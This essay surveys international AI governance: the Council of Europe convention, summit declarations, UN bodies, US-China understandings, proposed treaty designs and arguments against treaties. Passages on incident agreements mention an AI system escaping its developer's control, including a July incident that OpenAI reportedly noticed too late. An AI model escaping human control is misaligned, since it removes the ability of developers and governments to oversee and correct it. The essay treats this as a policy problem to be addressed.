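Governments have discussed AI at summits, at the United Nations and in meetings between presidents. Only one set of talks has produced a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention of 2024, which was still not in force in December 2026. The other talks have produced declarations, forums and, between the United States and China, a few partly unwritten promises.

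### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Many of its treaties are open to countries outside Europe, and Canada, Japan and the United States took part in the talks on AI.

The convention creates no new rights. As Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, explains, it applies existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI systems. Its duties fall into three groups:

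- Parties must make sure that public authorities, and companies working for them, follow principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability when they use AI.
- People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. They must also be told when they are dealing with a machine.
- Parties must keep assessing the risks to rights and democracy and take steps to reduce them. Their authorities should be able to ban or suspend some uses of AI.

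The text published by the Council of the EU requires each party to "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures to carry this out. The word "maintain" allows a state that already has suitable laws to join without passing new ones.

The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. It also does not limit how capable a system may be, so a government would not necessarily break the treaty if a company in its country trained a model that nobody could control.

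Enforcement is light too. Each party reports on its work within two years of joining and periodically after that. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* points out that the convention sets no common template for the reports and no fixed schedule for meetings of the parties. Those meetings could interpret the convention and propose changes to it but could not punish anyone.

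### How far it followed the AI Act

When the EU signed the convention, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. That was partly true, since the convention took several ideas from the Act, including duties that grow with the risk, a right to know when AI is in use, and supervised spaces for testing new products. Hoxtell interviewed people involved in the talks and found that the Commission had deliberately slowed them in 2022, while the EU was still writing the Act. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, after EU governments had given the Commission its instructions.

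The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out, but lost. American negotiators could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, because Congress had passed no general AI law and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

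The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes the treaty as regulating the private sector, while Hoxtell says it leaves most private activity out. Both are describing a compromise under which each party must address the risks that companies create, but can either apply the treaty's duties to companies or take other measures, and must declare which. Norway chose to apply the duties, as did the EU, which declared that it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

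The United States and the EU swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to stop governments that abuse human rights in the name of security from joining and claiming to comply. EU governments had just insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, so the Commission had no authority to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

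These talks are the most direct evidence so far of how national AI law affects a treaty. The EU's law supplied much of the content, but also an exemption. The lack of an American law limited what the treaty could require of companies. This fits the argument for regulating nationally first, since the United States could have accepted more obligations for companies if it had already had a federal statute.

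The talks fit the level-playing-field argument less well. The Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible text that more countries would sign, rather than pressing for strict rules on competitors. The AI Act would bind European companies regardless of the treaty's terms. No group of regulated companies pressed for stricter rules either. Hoxtell notes that business attendance at the main sessions fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, when companies could see that the treaty would add little to their costs.

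### One ratification in two years

The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

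The EU counts towards the five but is not itself a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 countries are members, but they will not ratify separately, because the EU decided that it alone should join. The three members must therefore come from the other 19:

46 − 27 = 19

Fifteen of those 19 have signed, so three more ratifications should be achievable. But the legal doctrine that let the EU join in one step also excluded more than half of the states whose ratifications could have brought the treaty into force.

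Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: domestic approval takes work, and governments may worry that the meetings of the parties will gradually develop common expectations that limit their choices at home while competitors stay out.

Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now governments mostly use it to show what they support and improve their reputation somewhat by doing so.

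Hoxtell thought in 2025 that the convention would probably get the five ratifications it needs, but that the United States was very unlikely to ratify under President Trump. The first countries to join will have unusual influence because they will write the rules for the meetings of the parties. If they require detailed public reports, the treaty could become more demanding than its text, but this might also deter countries that have not yet ratified.

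### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The summits brought in more of the countries that build advanced AI, but none of them tried to write a treaty.

| Summit | Main written result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | The United States and China both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises by 16 companies; 27 countries and the EU agree to work on thresholds for severe risk | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
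| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries on sharing AI's benefits and making it trustworthy | The American delegation signed but rejected global governance of AI |

The summit texts gained support as they moved away from catastrophic risk. The Bletchley declaration warned of that risk but did not say what anyone should do about it. The Seoul commitments came closest to a rule, because AI companies promised to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within them. In Paris the talks expanded to include jobs, energy use and access to AI. Britain complained that the Paris statement did not deal adequately with national security, while the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned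 against excessive regulation.

After companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both came to expect developers to write and follow frameworks of this kind. International soft law may therefore have influenced national regulation, the reverse of the order in the regulate-first argument. It is hard to know how much, because some companies had frameworks before Seoul.

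### The United Nations and the calls of 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not tell governments what policies to adopt, and its work excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

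The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogues are meant to let governments compare policies and discuss cooperation, and are not treaty negotiations. Members of the ozone treaty could use findings from its expert panels to tighten existing limits, but the UN's AI panel has no such limits to inform. The panel could still help with an earlier problem, governments' disagreement about whether the danger is real.

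Later efforts in 2026, such as September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and November's summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, did not create a binding treaty either. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested tying another initiative, the Paris Call, to market access, which could give a voluntary text some force. If the EU opened its market only to developers that met the text's standards, European law would bind developers to them, much as American and British licensing rules pushed foreign banks towards a common capital standard. But the EU would have to write those standards into law and accept the risk of American tariffs.

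### What the United States and China have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. China has since put more effort into multilateral forums. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and it has regularly called for the UN to have the main role. The Trump administration prefers to deal with Beijing directly.

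On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing two arrangements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the first is a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November. The second is a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The fact sheet did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

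The fact sheet calls the first arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Global Times (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

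| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet and China's own statement | What it is meant to achieve |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account of the meeting | Which decisions, and how much involvement |
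| AI under human control | China's account of what Xi said | Whether Trump agreed to anything specific |

None of these is a treaty. International law allows binding oral agreements, but neither public account suggests that the presidents meant to make one. The November understanding is also less well documented than the 2024 one between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their written accounts. The November understanding covers much more, since armies use AI for many decisions besides nuclear launches. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

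Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Both governments could work on those scenarios without revealing their weapons. Doing so would help them decide what the incident channel is for.

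Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. A chip agreement like Belfield's would probably need a similar rule, because a developer can rent computing power in another country without importing chips. Belfield's agreement would supply chips to states that regulate AI adequately, whereas the American controls aim to preserve a technological lead. Washington licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, but China cannot get full access by adopting better safety rules, so the controls give it little reason to adopt them.

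Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". His position seems to allow direct understandings with Xi but rule out a worldwide regulator. The United States is due to host the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December 2026, where the two governments would have another opportunity to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

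### A framework convention

Possible forms of a first treaty on advanced AI differ greatly in how much national law they need. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), by the legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI as an alternative to separate agreements on each problem. Parties to a framework convention would first accept general duties and set up institutions, then negotiate protocols with specific limits.

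This approach requires the least change to national law at the start. A government might need only a responsible authority, a way to collect reports and a general policy on severe risks. The EU could join under existing law, and China could probably do so with modest changes. If the first text required only cooperation and information that the US government already had, the American president could reasonably argue that joining needed no new legislation.

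The risk with a framework treaty is that the protocols never follow. Governments added limits to the ozone convention within two years because they were under pressure from several sources. A framework does not create that pressure, but it gives governments a forum for negotiating when the pressure comes.

A framework convention on AI could be stricter than the Council of Europe's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues with two levels of risk. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop AI above the "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. States could sign the general text first and leave the two levels to a protocol, but this would postpone the hardest part of the negotiation.

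### A treaty that takes effect when AI becomes dangerous

Scholefield and colleagues want a conditional treaty built on the network of AI safety institutes described earlier. The network could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Audits would apply above a computing threshold and cover the model and its developer's security and risk management.

The condition could make it easier for governments that disagree about the danger to sign the same text. A government that thinks loss of control very unlikely would expect the pause never to happen, so it would see little sacrifice in promising to accept one. A more worried government would get the protection it wanted. The two racing states in the earlier example could disagree about the probability of losing control as long as they agreed on what evidence would settle the question.

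Agreeing on that evidence is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A model that answers biology exam questions well might still be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

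Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag

(10 × 0.9) + (190 × 0.1) = 9 + 19 = 28 models

Only nine of the 28 models would be dangerous, and the test would miss one dangerous model. After several expensive pauses for harmless models, a government might start to ignore the institutes. If the institutes demanded stronger evidence before acting, they would miss more dangerous models.

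Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests starting from evidence that would convince almost any policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether AI lets untrained people carry out the steps needed to make a biological weapon. The treaty could name such tests in advance. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. When the evidence is weak, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under theirs.

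The computing threshold would be controversial too. Scholefield and colleagues find that treaty proposals generally set it much lower than national laws do. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, the campaigner Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴ and PauseAI 10²⁵. Bilge would also ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the 10²⁶ at which California's law begins to apply. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with more computing than the three lowest proposed thresholds, but less than the EU's and California's. A treaty would be easier to agree on if it used the familiar figure of 10²⁶, since the lower figures would require nearly every government to rewrite its rules.

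National law would also have to give someone the power to carry out a pause, because existing powers to block a release are not designed to stop a training run on an outside body's instructions. A government could pass such a law in advance and have it take effect only when the treaty's condition was met.

### A short list of prohibitions

Another possibility is a treaty that bans a few uses or kinds of AI. Such bans are often called red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree on a set of bans by the end of 2026. No such binding agreement existed in early December.

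Different red lines would need very different national laws. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would apply only to governments, which already control their own weapons, so a president could carry it out by order. A ban on AI helping people make biological weapons would need rules for companies and an agreed test of what counts as help. A ban on superintelligence would need a definition of the term, and each country would need authority over training and internal use. The American and British bills of September 2026 already define superintelligence very differently.

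A short treaty is easier to understand and leaves less room for disputes about values. It could still fail over what it left out, as the proposed worldwide ban on cloning did. Negotiators could say explicitly that leaving a subject out does not imply approval. That might satisfy governments worried about the legal effect of the omission, but probably not those that wanted the omitted ban itself.

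The red lines with the most support may also change state behavior the least. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be what Downs and colleagues call shallow, meaning that it would require little of states beyond what they would do anyway. It could still give nuclear-armed states a reason to explain their safeguards to each other.

### A US-China agreement that others join

The two leading AI states could also make an agreement and then open it to others. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, submitting matching drafts in 1967 before the wider talks finished. This method includes the most important countries from the start and lets them settle the hardest question between themselves.

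An agreement on incidents would be the most natural first step. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement is a better model for this than the Cold War hotline, which Berkowitz notes people have compared to the new channel. The hotline only gave leaders a way to communicate, whereas the 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote.

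An AI version might require each country to notify the other when a system escaped its developer's control and threatened computers in the other country. Under existing law, the president could sign such an agreement and promise to pass on what the American government knew. But the government might know very little as long as no federal statute requires developers to report such events. A federal reporting law would make the agreement much more useful, though it would not help when developers notice an escape too late, as OpenAI did in July.

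If the two countries later made a broader agreement, for example on limits on AI training, other countries might resent rules they had no part in writing. The two countries could offer them access to safety research, chips or AI services, as nuclear states offered civilian nuclear technology. If they offered only restrictions, countries such as France and India would have good reason to stay out.

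| Form | National law needed to join | Closest existing basis | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | An authority, reports and a general risk policy | EU law; parts of Chinese law | Limits never follow |
| Conditional treaty | Audits and power to stop training | Audit rules in Illinois and the EU code | States dispute the evidence when a pause is due |
| Red lines on government use | Often only an executive order | Military policies | Bans only what nobody wants |
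| Red lines on companies | A prohibition, tests and penalties | The AI Act's bans on some uses | Disputes over definitions and omissions |
| US-China incident agreement | Little, but reporting laws make it work better | The September channel; state and EU reporting laws | Governments learn of incidents too late |

Governments could combine these forms by starting with an incident agreement, then using a framework convention to bring in other countries, and adding the conditional pause as a protocol once researchers had better tests. Each step would require more domestic authority than the last, so governments would have to pass national legislation as they negotiated.

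### The case against any AI safety treaty

Some people think the United States should reject all of these forms. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride, then a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, support dialogue between countries but oppose binding limits on American AI.

They first argue that American leadership in AI is important to the country's security and benefits its allies. A treaty would slow the United States and let other countries catch up or overtake it. If China then led, it would shape the technology according to its own political values. They consider this more dangerous than the harms that treaty supporters fear, many of which they think are exaggerated.

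A lead is worth protecting only if its holder can control what it builds, as the earlier example of two racing states showed. McBride and Thierer say little about loss of control, the danger that most worries treaty supporters. The July attack makes that danger harder to treat as distant, although it does not show that a system would permanently escape human control. McBride and Thierer's argument is stronger against a treaty that binds only democracies than against one that takes effect only once named rivals have joined.

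McBride and Thierer also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means. People within a single country disagree about which values a model should reflect, and a treaty that controlled what models can do might restrict speech. They ask whether other governments could press the United States to give up First Amendment protections for free speech.

This is a serious objection to a treaty about values, and the Council of Europe's convention partly confirms it, because the convention's principles are so general that each party decides what they require. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report an escaped AI system, because countries can accept that duty without agreeing about politics or free speech. The constitutional worry is also weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot free the American government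 from the Constitution's limits. A court could therefore refuse to enforce a treaty rule that violated the First Amendment.

McBride and Thierer's third argument is about inspection. They write that nuclear controls had a clear goal and relied on scarce materials, whereas the resources needed to train advanced AI are becoming more widely available. In their view, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments would grant. Safety institutes had already struggled to get early access from companies in friendly countries.

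Röhrlich's history suggests that the nuclear goal was never so clear, because states argued for decades about which activities were peaceful. Developers have also become more willing to give access since January 2025, but they can give it to their own government or a chosen evaluator much more easily than to a rival state. While the less intrusive verification methods remain unfinished, McBride and Thierer are right that states would find it very hard to accept a treaty that depended on full inspection.

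Treaty-first campaigners such as Miotti agree with McBride and Thierer that monitoring will get harder. The campaigners see this as a reason to act soon, while McBride and Thierer see it as a reason not to rely on a treaty. A treaty that can be monitored for only ten years could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to control advanced systems, but not if it merely postponed the race to build them.

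McBride and Thierer expect authoritarian states to cheat. They write that global AI safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations", and that such states use international talks to weaken democratic norms. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for their concern about cheating, but the Soviet Union largely kept to the 1963 test ban, which counts against "never".

Democracies also back away from their promises, as the United States did when it paused foreign bribery cases. It has since refused the Paris statement on AI, which China signed, and the UN text on the scientific panel, which China supported. Both texts were non-binding and required little of China, so they do not show that Beijing would obey a strict treaty. Still, the American refusals show that China is not the only obstacle, and a treaty would need terms that could survive a change of government in Washington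 as well as secrecy in Beijing.
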